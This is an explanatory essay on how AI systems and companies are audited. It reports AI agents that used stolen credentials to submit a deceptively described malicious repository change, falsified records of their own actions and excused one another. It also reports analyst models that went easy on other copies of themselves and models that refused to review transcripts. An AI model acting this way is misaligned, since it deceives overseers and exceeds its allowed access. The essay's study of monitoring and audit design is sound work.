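Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the total to 10,000 typical novels. Reading one novel's worth a day each, the three investigators would have needed about nine years to read everything.

The investigators instead used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, often with one agent directing many others. The agents looked for patterns and picked out a few passages for the investigators to read. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often didn't highlight what was most important. The investigators checked what they could, but had to accept a lot of it without checking.

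Some of the mistakes were ordinary. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The results also depended heavily on definitions. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Looser earlier searches, which also counted some other kinds of tampering, gave about 50%.

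The analysts also often sided with the agents they were reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to look again, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", meaning the other attackers on the message board.

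Wijk and colleagues worry that such sympathy made the agents seem less deceptive than they were, and perhaps also more impressive and better coordinated. The first error would lead readers to underestimate the danger and the second to overestimate it, so readers can't correct for both by assuming that things were worse than reported.

The AI analysts might also have lied. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to review the incident, but it also powered about 5% of the agents involved, so it was reviewing the conduct of other copies of itself. The investigators found no case of lying but aren't confident they would have noticed one. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that they didn't believe the model had deceived them but couldn't confirm it.

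The evidence was not entirely reliable either, because the agents had falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases.

Greenblatt half-jokingly called the whole effort a "slop-vestigation", but judged in a post reproduced by the newsletter The Code that the team had mapped out the overall story and understood the agents' reasoning on some important topics fairly well. This seems reasonable, because Hugging Face's and OpenAI's own records support the main sequence of events, and counting the messages doesn't require an AI to judge anyone's motives. The percentages for what agents intended are much less certain.

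According to the paper, a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But no human had enough time, so the realistic alternative was for people to read a tiny sample and learn much less.

### How accurate are AI auditors?

The investigators couldn't measure how often their analysts were wrong, because nobody had a correct answer for each transcript. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) used answers from people. METR had gathered transcripts of AI agents working on its tests and had human reviewers label a subset of them for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to find the same cases.

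The researchers looked at sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) and reward hacking (cheating to get a good score without doing what the task was meant to require). At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

These results are encouraging, but an investigation like the one at OpenAI would probably be harder. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because people had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. The labels came from human reviewers, so an auditor gets no credit for noticing something the reviewers missed. The agents at OpenAI also wrote to one another in compressed jargon and excused one another's conduct, which may have misled the analysts there.

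Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have solved this, but they wanted to stay close to METR's original wording. OpenAI's filters against hacking also interfered at first with Wijk and colleagues' analysis of a hacking incident. An auditor's refusal gives false assurance only if someone counts it as a clean result.

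### What 80% and 5% mean in practice

Suppose an auditor with these error rates reads 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% (100) are bad. It catches 80 of the bad ones and misses 20. It flags 5% of the 9,900 good ones, which makes 495 false alarms. Of the 575 transcripts it flags, only about 14% are bad. By Bayes' rule, this percentage depends heavily on how common bad transcripts are.

| Bad transcripts | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flagged transcripts that are bad |
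|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 94% |

An investigator who already knows that something went wrong is often near the bottom of the table. More than half of the agents that used the message board joined the attack, so false alarms would have been a fairly small problem there. A company that monitors all its agents on an ordinary day is nearer the top.

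Such an auditor is good enough to decide which transcripts people should read first. If a person needs half an hour for each transcript, reading the 575 flagged ones takes about 290 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for all of them. The person will find four-fifths of the bad transcripts with about 6% of the work. This is a good trade-off if the aim is to collect examples or to find common problems that the developer can fix.

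Hall and Thompson also consider AI auditors extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, since individual mistakes matter less. If the auditor flags a share f of all transcripts, has a catch rate s and raises false alarms on a share a of the good ones, the true share of bad transcripts is

p = (f − a)/(s − a).

In the example, f is 5.75%, which gives the correct answer of 1%. But when bad behaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate, a, can make the estimate badly wrong. If the investigator assumes 5% and the real false-alarm rate is 6%, the formula gives 2.3% instead of 1%. If the real false-alarm rate is 4%, the formula gives a negative number. When 30% of transcripts are bad, the same errors move the estimate only to 31% or 29%. For rare behaviour, it's safer to have people check the flagged transcripts. They would find 80 bad ones, and dividing by the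 catch rate of 80% gives an estimated total of 100 bad transcripts.

The auditor is not good enough to show that nothing bad happened. If there are only five bad transcripts and the auditor has an independent 80% chance of catching each, it will miss at least one about two-thirds of the time. Hall and Thompson reach the same conclusion for any setting where catching nearly every case is very important.

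The auditor could help raise the alarm during an incident if many agents attacked, but it would help less if the attack depended on one agent. Among 10,000 innocent transcripts, it would flag 500. If 700 attackers joined in, it would flag about 560 more, and somebody should notice that the total had roughly doubled. But the attack on Hugging Face depended on one agent that found working credentials, and its transcript would have been one more flag among 500. The calculation also assumes that the auditor's mistakes are independent. If it accepts "approval from the board" as an excuse from one attacker, it may accept it from all 700.

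OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At half an hour each, 500 false alarms would take 250 hours of work, so a company would need a much stricter threshold for such alerts, which would also miss more real cases.

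A second auditor could help. If two auditors each miss 20% of bad transcripts independently, and people read everything that either one flags, the pair would miss four of the 100 bad transcripts in the example and raise about 965 false alarms. Two copies of the same model would help much less, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Models from different companies would probably be more independent, but a developer may not want to send a secret model's reasoning to a competitor. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models judge other models from the same company more leniently.

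## What goes wrong when a company chooses and pays its own auditor?

METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI, but many outside auditors earn their living from the companies they examine. The company usually also picks the auditor, agrees on the scope, controls what the auditor sees and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Each of these powers can soften the findings even if nobody lies.

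### How lenient auditors keep the work

Suppose a company needs an audit every year. It asks several firms for proposals and hires the one that promises the quickest and least disruptive visit. The company and the auditor agree on a scope, which may leave out a product the company is worried about. During the visit, the company's staff choose which documents to hand over and whom the auditor meets. They see a draft of the report and can argue about the wording. If the final report is still harsh, the company can look for another auditor next year.

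When companies choose their own auditors, the market drifts towards leniency even if no auditor lowers its standards. Suppose strict auditors fail 40% of their clients each year, lenient ones fail 10%, and each kind starts with half the market. If half of the companies that fail switch to the other kind of auditor, strict auditors lose 20% of their clients a year and lenient ones lose 5%. Lenient auditors have 73% of the market after five years, and their share eventually levels off at 80%. By then, the overall failure rate has fallen from 25% to 16%, although no company has become safer.

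Strict auditors who lose clients also have a reason to become more lenient. The reason is stronger if they sell the same client other services, because a harsh report could then cost them much more than the audit fee. Auditors also have a reason to stay strict, because a certificate from a firm known for passing everyone is worth little. But buyers can punish a lenient firm only if they find out it is lenient, which is difficult when most of the report is confidential.

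Governments let companies choose and pay their own auditors largely to save money. William Kovacic, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to supervise privacy "on the cheap".

### Fraud, leniency and honest dependence

An audit can produce a misleading pass in three different ways. A company might tell its auditor that it reviews every complaint about its chatbot within a day.

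- **Fraud.** The company forges the complaints log, or the auditor signs a report that they know to be false.
- **Leniency.** The auditor finds that a third of the reviews took a week, and describes this as "minor delays".
- **Honest dependence.** The company's software exports only the complaints that staff have closed. The auditor checks them carefully and finds that every one met the deadline.

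A more honest auditor would help with leniency and some fraud, but not with the incomplete export, because only an auditor who could search the complaints system directly would find the missing cases. In the best-documented case of a wrong audit, the cause looks more like the auditor's dependence on the company than a bought result. People who discover that an audit was wrong often suspect that the company bought the result, and sometimes they are right.

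### PwC's assessments of Facebook

A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC. In its report on the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". About a year later, the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users.

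The Cambridge Analytica case only partly overlapped with the period that PwC's 2017 report covered. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) reports that an app had collected the data in 2014, when Facebook still allowed apps to take information about a user's friends. That was during the period of PwC's previous assessment. But Facebook learned that the app's developer had sold the data to Cambridge Analytica in late 2015, well inside the period of the 2017 report. Many existing apps also kept their access to friends' data under the old rules until 30 April 2015, 11 weeks into that period.

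PwC did a substantial amount of work. Facebook (2013) described 15 weeks of work at its headquarters and more than 65 in-person meetings when it sent the FTC the first assessment. For the second, Facebook (2015) reported that its programme consisted of nine "assertions", or statements by management about the programme, supported by 61 controls. PwC tested these controls, which are procedures meant to make the assertions true.

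In an attestation, management selects the criteria and the assessor looks for evidence that the company meets them, as Gray (2018) explains in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar scheme to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. Facebook and Google both used customised checklists, although they could have adopted the accounting profession's detailed privacy principles. Google's list had only seven points, including that it had a written privacy programme and employees working on it.

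The word "tested" can also suggest a more demanding check than the auditor performed. In auditing, an "inquiry test" may be an interview in which employees confirm what management has already asserted. Gray contrasts checking a strong-password rule by reading the policy with checking it by trying to open an account with a weak password. Gray had only heavily redacted versions of the reports, so PwC may have done more demanding tests than those versions show.

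### What PwC wasn't told

Facebook claimed in these assessments that it had controls to detect serious misuse by app developers. In a complaint against the company, the US Department of Justice (2019) alleged that Facebook generally didn't screen developers before giving them access to vast amounts of data. According to the complaint, an automated tool checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but nobody checked that the policy met Facebook's rules.

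Facebook relied instead on punishing developers after they broke the rules. According to the complaint, how severely and quickly it punished a developer depended partly on how much money that developer brought in. Facebook did not tell its assessor this, and none of the assessments mentioned it. After investigating for more than a year, the FTC (2019) also concluded that financial considerations had affected Facebook's enforcement.

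An assessor could have passed this system in good faith. If PwC had sampled violations and found that Facebook had responded to each, the control would have seemed to work. To see the problem, PwC would have had to compare the penalties for valuable partners with those for everyone else. That would have required good records, but the Department of Justice alleged that Facebook had no organised system for tracking the data it had released. This is therefore mainly a case of an honest assessor depending on the company it assessed, made worse by a standard that Facebook had written. The evidence here doesn't show that PwC knew about the uneven penalties and kept quiet.

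PwC did report at least one embarrassing weakness. In 2013, it tested Facebook's data-sharing partnerships with Microsoft and the maker of BlackBerry phones, and found "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether these partners followed its data policies. The finding was redacted, and the public learned of it only in November 2018, after Facebook described it in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden and Wyden shared the letter with the New York Times, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018).

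### Who the client was

Companies under FTC orders largely dictate the scope of each assessment, according to a New York Times report quoted by the privacy association IAPP. In June 2015, the FTC was unsure whether PwC's assessment of Facebook had included the companies Facebook had recently bought, so it asked Facebook. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it to the FTC. PwC explained that it had left out businesses that Facebook ran independently, except where they used Facebook's controls, because the order required a privacy programme only for Facebook itself.

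The limit came from how PwC and Facebook read the order, so it wasn't necessarily an attempt to hide anything, and PwC offered to speak to FTC staff. But the FTC had demanded the assessment and still had to ask Facebook, the company it was investigating, what the assessment meant. The FTC asked a similar question about the next assessment in 2017. This time PwC replied in a short letter that Facebook's own description of the process was consistent with PwC's report.

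By contrast, Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commissioner, examined Facebook in 2011 and 2012 and, Gray reports, required 45 specific privacy changes. The comparison isn't exact, since the Irish office applied European law, which is stricter, but the office did choose its own questions.

The FTC's assessments could even protect a company from action by the agency. In a case about the identity-protection firm LifeLock, one FTC commissioner argued that the agency shouldn't fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. On that view, approval from an assessor the company chose, using criteria the company wrote, would limit what the FTC could do.

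### What changed after 2019

Under a new order that took effect in April 2020, Facebook still proposed its assessor, but the FTC, the Department of Justice and a committee of Facebook's board all had to approve the choice. The assessor, the consultancy Protiviti, wrote more than 230 pages about the first six months of a redesigned privacy programme. In its cover letter to the FTC, Facebook (2021) stressed the praise for its investments but acknowledged that the assessor had identified "gaps and weaknesses", as the order required.

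MLex, a news service that obtained the documents, reports that Protiviti found the foundations of an effective programme in place, though some parts were less complete than others. Protiviti also found that Facebook had yet to establish fully independent oversight of privacy. Facebook and the FTC redacted the specific gaps, so the public can't tell how serious they were.

Protiviti's report was more openly critical than PwC's 2017 verdict, but this may not be because the government approved the assessor. The programme was only six months old, and Facebook had predicted that it would need more work. The order also required the assessor to list weaknesses. That change may matter most, because an assessor who has to report weaknesses doesn't offend the client just by reporting some.

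Newer FTC orders require assessors to do their own testing, sampling and fact-finding instead of relying on what management tells them, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The same article says these assessments are widely regarded as the largest single cost of an FTC order, so companies have a motive to resist them.

### The accusations against Delve

Nobody has shown that PwC lied, but Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 that sells compliance software, has been accused of outright fraud. Delve helps companies obtain documents such as SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Many large businesses ask for a SOC 2 report before buying software.

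*Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) is an anonymous account by someone who reports working for one of Delve's clients. It describes an email that told several hundred clients that their confidential audit reports were fraudulent and had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. Staff at several clients then compared notes. They accuse Delve of writing the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, before any auditor had looked at the evidence, and of producing identical reports for all its clients, which they allege the audit firms simply signed.

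According to the post, clients could also accept ready-made evidence with a click, including minutes of board meetings that had never happened, three invented security incidents and a standard list of ten risks. Delve gave each client a public "trust page" that listed security measures before the client had done any work. The author's page listed a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, though the company had only run an automated scan.

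Delve denies the accusations. According to the post, Delve's leaders "flat-out denied everything" when clients asked, and the company blames jealous competitors. The anonymous author is obviously angry and may have motives that readers can't check. But the author also admits that their own company knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because it didn't have time to rewrite them. Someone is unlikely to invent such an unflattering detail just to make Delve look bad, but the admission doesn't prove the more serious claim that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions.

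Identical wording would be weak evidence on its own, because auditors reuse templates and many companies have similar controls. It would be much stronger evidence if the repeated passages described what an auditor had found at a particular company. A professional body could best settle the question by asking the audit firms for their working papers. An auditor who did the tests should have notes, samples and correspondence that differ from client to client.

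The author says Delve told clients it had never failed an audit, which would be worrying even if nobody had forged anything. If Delve had 300 clients, and each had only a 1% chance of a failure that a careful auditor would report, the chance of no failures would be about 5%. The perfect record could have an innocent explanation, since companies often fix problems before the auditor finishes, but it is no reason to trust the auditors more.

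A low price is another warning sign. One company was offered a SOC 2 report for $15,000 and ended up paying $6,000 for the report, a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the test, that would be $30 an hour.

An intermediary like Delve also changes who has power over the auditor. The post alleges that more than 99% of Delve's clients had used one of two audit firms over the previous six months. An auditor who fails a client ordinarily risks losing only that client, but one who gets hundreds of clients through a single software company could lose them all by failing too many, which would put pressure on an honest firm too.

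### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives company-hired auditors a much larger job. These outside auditors check whether the biggest platforms and search engines have met their duties under the Act, including the duty to assess the risks they create in four areas: illegal content, fundamental rights, democratic processes, and other harms such as those to public health.

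In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) point out that the law lists the risks but doesn't specify how to assess complicated, changing systems. A platform can therefore choose how to measure its effect on elections, much as Facebook chose its own privacy criteria. They warn that traditional audit firms may reduce ambitious ideas about auditing algorithms to standard procedures. Subcontracting, tight deadlines and the firms' many other lines of business could weaken the audits further.

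They based this forecast on the law, companies' responses to official consultations and the services that audit firms advertised. The practice was only beginning when they wrote, so they were not judging finished audits.

The European Commission can also assess whether platforms comply, so its findings could help test the forecast. If an auditor passes a platform on some duty and the Commission later finds that the platform broke it, the auditor may have been lenient. But the platform may instead have changed a feature after the audit, or the Commission may have looked at an earlier year. The two may also have applied different standards. The law requires platforms to assess systemic risks "diligently", and an auditor might accept a well-documented process while the Commission asks whether the process found the risk. The auditor's conclusion would then be accurate by the standard it used.

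The choice of cases to compare can also make auditors look worse than they are. Suppose there are 100 breaches and the auditors catch 90. If the Commission investigates only duties on which platforms passed, all the breaches it finds will be among the ten the auditors missed, and very good auditors will seem to have caught nothing. A fair comparison would also include the breaches that auditors reported and the investigations in which the Commission agreed with a pass.

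The Act also lets independent researchers apply through the authorities for access to a platform's data, and the platform must supply it or offer an effective alternative. Unlike hired auditors, these researchers don't need the platform to hire them again. The UK's Online Safety Act created no such route to data and only required the regulator to report on researchers' access.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

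Honest dependence is an even greater problem at frontier AI companies, where most outside evaluators have had little more access than ordinary users. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside these companies. He was calling for the industry to slow the development of more capable models, and wanted outsiders to be able to verify the slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

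Letting evaluators search the company's systems could solve much of the problem PwC had at Facebook, because they wouldn't have to rely on what managers remember to mention. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and mainly needs access to people. PwC's experience suggests it also matters who picks those people. Its first assessment involved more than 65 meetings, and Facebook still never told PwC about the uneven penalties.

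But this kind of access may make evaluators lenient, even if it makes them less dependent on the company. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the staff drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Even evaluators who take no money from the company might come to share its view of which risks are serious.

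These warnings come from experience, not from a measurement of how often embedded evaluators become too lenient. There is some evidence of the pressure, though. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and still admitted that wanting to keep companies open to outsiders had affected some of their judgement calls. There is also no easy compromise on the length of a stay, because evaluators may need months to understand how a company trains and tests its models, and they make friends with its staff during that time.

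Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody else can check that role's work. People with these skills could also work for the companies they audit, and auditors who hope for a job there have another reason to soften their criticism.

### The right to redact

Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo objects that a company has "already lost the game in terms of safety" if its first proposal reserves the right to hold things back. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial, not technical.

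Chiodo's objection goes too far if it means that companies should redact nothing. A report that explained how to get round a model's safeguards or how to steal the model could do harm. "Proprietary" is the weakest of the three grounds, because it could cover almost everything about how a company trains its models. Suppose evaluators find that a training method makes a model more deceptive. Anthropic couldn't remove the finding for being embarrassing, but it could remove the description of the method, and readers might then be unable to tell whether the problem affects other models.

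The dispute is therefore mostly about who decides. Evaluators can state whether the company removed anything important, as in the Hugging Face investigation, but this helps only if they are willing to disagree openly with the company.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. By 2 October 2026, news outlets were reporting that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after an internal investigation. Some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

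On 9 October, OpenAI said that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. Chan (2026) notes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company was no more specific.

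The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

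Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it something the rules forbid, and a company with dangerous technology needs such rules. A company can also enforce a reasonable rule more harshly against people who have caused it trouble, as Facebook allegedly did with developers who brought in less money. Outsiders would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI has treated similar breaches to know which account is closer to the truth.

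The dismissals could affect later audits whichever side is right. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. Suppose 20 employees know about a problem, and each has an independent 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has an 88% chance of hearing about it. If fear for their jobs cuts each employee's chance of mentioning it to 1%, the evaluator's chance of hearing about it falls to 18%. The evaluator would have the same contract, desk and right to publish in both cases, and would probably never know what the staff had decided not to mention.

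## How can assessments be designed so that they are harder to misread?

Even an independent auditor with good access can write a report that people misunderstand. Researchers have proposed remedies including labels for how much confidence an audit justifies, expiry dates for findings, standard lists of what to disclose, and safety cases written to be easy to challenge. Most of these give readers more information, but few researchers have checked whether readers understand it.

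### Four levels of assurance

A buyer who hears that a company has "passed an audit" can't tell whether the auditor spent three weeks with a chatbot or three years inside the company. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would show the difference.

At Level 1, "limited assurance", an auditor checks one system over a few weeks to a few months. The auditor can test several versions, with the filters on and off, but sees few internal documents and largely accepts the company's statements without verifying them. A reader may conclude that standard tests revealed no glaring problem in that system, but not that staff follow the company's written policies or that its other systems are safe.

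At level 2, "moderate assurance", the audit takes months and also covers how the company works. Auditors see samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and some of the model's inner workings. They interview staff in several departments, repeat some of the company's own tests, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They rely mainly on this direct evidence but still assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. A reader may conclude that the company did the sampled tests as described and followed its rules in the areas examined, but the audit could still miss a secret training run.

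Level 3, "high assurance", takes several years. Auditors have full access to every model and the authority to examine any decision. They track how the company uses its computing power, so they should be able to detect a large undisclosed training run. They verify everything important themselves, but they must assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A reader may treat the conclusion as very likely true unless they suspect extremely sophisticated deception.

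Level 4, "very high assurance", should hold even if the company tries hard to cheat. Several separately chosen teams make unannounced inspections and check records and hardware for tampering. Governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China. A completely new method of evasion could still succeed.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They very roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. They judge levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but in January 2026 they thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

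The labels would help readers who trust weak evidence too much, but people could also misread the labels. A level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at level 3 that a company's safeguards are terrible, yet a buyer who sees "AI Assurance Level 3" in an advertisement will probably take it as praise. Nobody has estimated a catch rate for each level, so a buyer can't use Bayes' rule to work out how much a "moderate" level of assurance should change their estimate of the risk.

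Some assessments also won't fit a single level. METR's investigators at OpenAI had internal transcripts, which is closer to level 2, but only six days on site, less than level 1 usually takes. Brundage and colleagues describe the levels as preliminary sketches, and based them on practice in fields such as finance, aviation and arms control, not on tests with readers.

### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions fails. This would help people who might otherwise keep relying on a result after the system has changed. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar rule for the US Department of Defense, under which a claim of assurance would apply only within the system's defined scope and would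 depend on continued work to maintain it.

Suppose an auditor spends a month assessing a health chatbot that can't use the internet. The report is at level 1 and covers version 4 in English, with the filters and standing instructions in use on 1 June. It excludes other languages and the developer's research models. On 1 September, the developer lets the chatbot search the web.

| Finding in June | Assumption | Status in September |
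|---|---|---|
| It refused 980 of 1,000 requests for help with insurance fraud | The model reads only what the user types | Lapsed: a web page could contain instructions that the model follows |
| It gave a wrong dose in 12 of 2,000 answers about medicines | Answers come only from what the model learned in training | Lapsed: answers now also depend on the pages it finds |
| The company's procedure requires staff to review serious complaints within a day | The procedure stays the same | Still valid |

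The developer hasn't changed the model, so the version number is still 4. If the auditor had listed only the version, the whole report would still look current in September. "Lapsed" means that nobody has up-to-date evidence, so a reader who treats a lapsed finding as a fail raises a false alarm. The chatbot may give better doses now that it can look them up.

Auditors monitor the system only at level 2 and above, so at level 1 they depend on the developer to tell them about the web search. Expiry conditions are therefore least reliable for level 1 audits, which are the most feasible today. They could even mislead readers who take "still valid" to mean that someone has checked recently.

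Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus on which changes are big enough to require a new check. Suppose a developer makes 100 changes a year, and four of them affect safety. If every change cancels the findings, 96% of the cancellations are unnecessary, and readers will probably learn to ignore them. If the developer reports only ten changes, including three of the four that affect safety, the findings will wrongly be treated as valid after the fourth.

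Running a full level 1 audit after each of five major updates in a year would cost an estimated $1.5 million to $3 million. Brundage and colleagues instead propose checking each part as often as it tends to change. Auditors would examine management once or twice a year and review major releases as they happen, while software would monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

### What developers leave out

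A report can also mislead readers through omissions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria include the number of questions, the exact model version, the margin of error, human experts' scores and any notable disagreement among staff.

Developers should also report whether they tried other test conditions, and the results. In a hypothetical example, a model averages 47% in the ordinary set-up, but scores 64% with extra software, more resources and the best of five attempts. Human experts average 62%. Reporting only the first score would make the model look much weaker than the experts, although it can roughly match them.

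Another criterion addresses Mowshowitz's complaint that readers can't tell what would have counted as a fail. Developers should state which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they told anyone credible this before the test. In the standard's example, a developer tells the British and American government testers in advance that it will raise the model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more tests.

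In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, and fully met eight of those. No report met the other seven. For example, none included a sample question or stated what would have overturned its conclusion.

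OpenAI left out a limitation of one test, which hid an improvement in a dangerous skill. It reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, using an easier version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's makers later required both models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, but not that this version might be too easy to separate the two models. The makers published their recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out.

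All three reports appeared before the standard, so the comparison can't show whether the standard improves reporting. The scoring also required judgement, and the researchers settled a few disagreements by majority vote. More importantly, McCaslin and colleagues grade how well a developer describes a test, not whether the test is good. A developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a useless test, and a careless reader might mistake "28 out of 28" for a safety score.

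Fuller reports can also reveal dangerous details. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* publishing a study's limitations but sharing detailed methods only within trusted networks. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show sensitive details to an independent organisation and publish that organisation's statement about them. This keeps the details private, but readers have to trust the organisation.

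Governments have begun to write guidance too. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators be open by default and disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) contains guidance for outside evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

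Poor reporting extends beyond tests of dangerous skills. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Missing details don't make a score wrong, but a reader who sees a single score should allow that another tester might get a different one.

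### Safety cases that invite attack

A safety case sets out its reasoning, so outsiders can look for weak steps. The main objection is that its writers are trying to reach a particular conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, which is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Developers who want to show that a model can't carry out cyberattacks might unintentionally choose practice tasks that are unlikely to reveal its abilities. A similar bias undermined the Nimrod safety case.

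One response is to require assessors to record reasons to doubt their own argument, which engineers call "defeaters". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot gives no useful help with biological weapons, because specialists tried and failed to extract any. A transcript in which the chatbot gives such help would rebut the claim, while evidence that the specialists had only two days would undercut the support for it.

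An undercutting defeater can greatly weaken an argument if several parts of the argument depend on the same evidence. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the model gives no useful help, and 90% sure that its filters would block any help the model did give. If these are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one protection works. But suppose the same specialists tested both, and there is a 5% chance that they weren't skilled enough for either result to mean anything. The evidence then supports only about 94% confidence, so the doubt has grown from 1% to about 6%.

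People rarely have such numbers. Methods for calculating confidence were still a research topic in 2021, and assessors often just judged that the remaining doubts were no longer significant and called their confidence "adequate". A long list of answered doubts can give false assurance if they chose only doubts they could answer. It would be safer to let outsiders add to the list and to put the unresolved doubts on the first page.

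A framework's wording can also blur the difference between evidence and belief. Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence, but they call a system "assured" when the relevant people have sufficient confidence in it and have accepted the argument. If those people are too easily convinced, a system could be called "assured" without good grounds.

### A prototype tried on two systems

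In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed and tried out a complete assessment. It consists of a chart of who is responsible for each stage of a project, interview questions for each role, a scoring guide and a report template. Assessors rate both the process and its outcomes at each stage, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and then give the whole system one of four grades.

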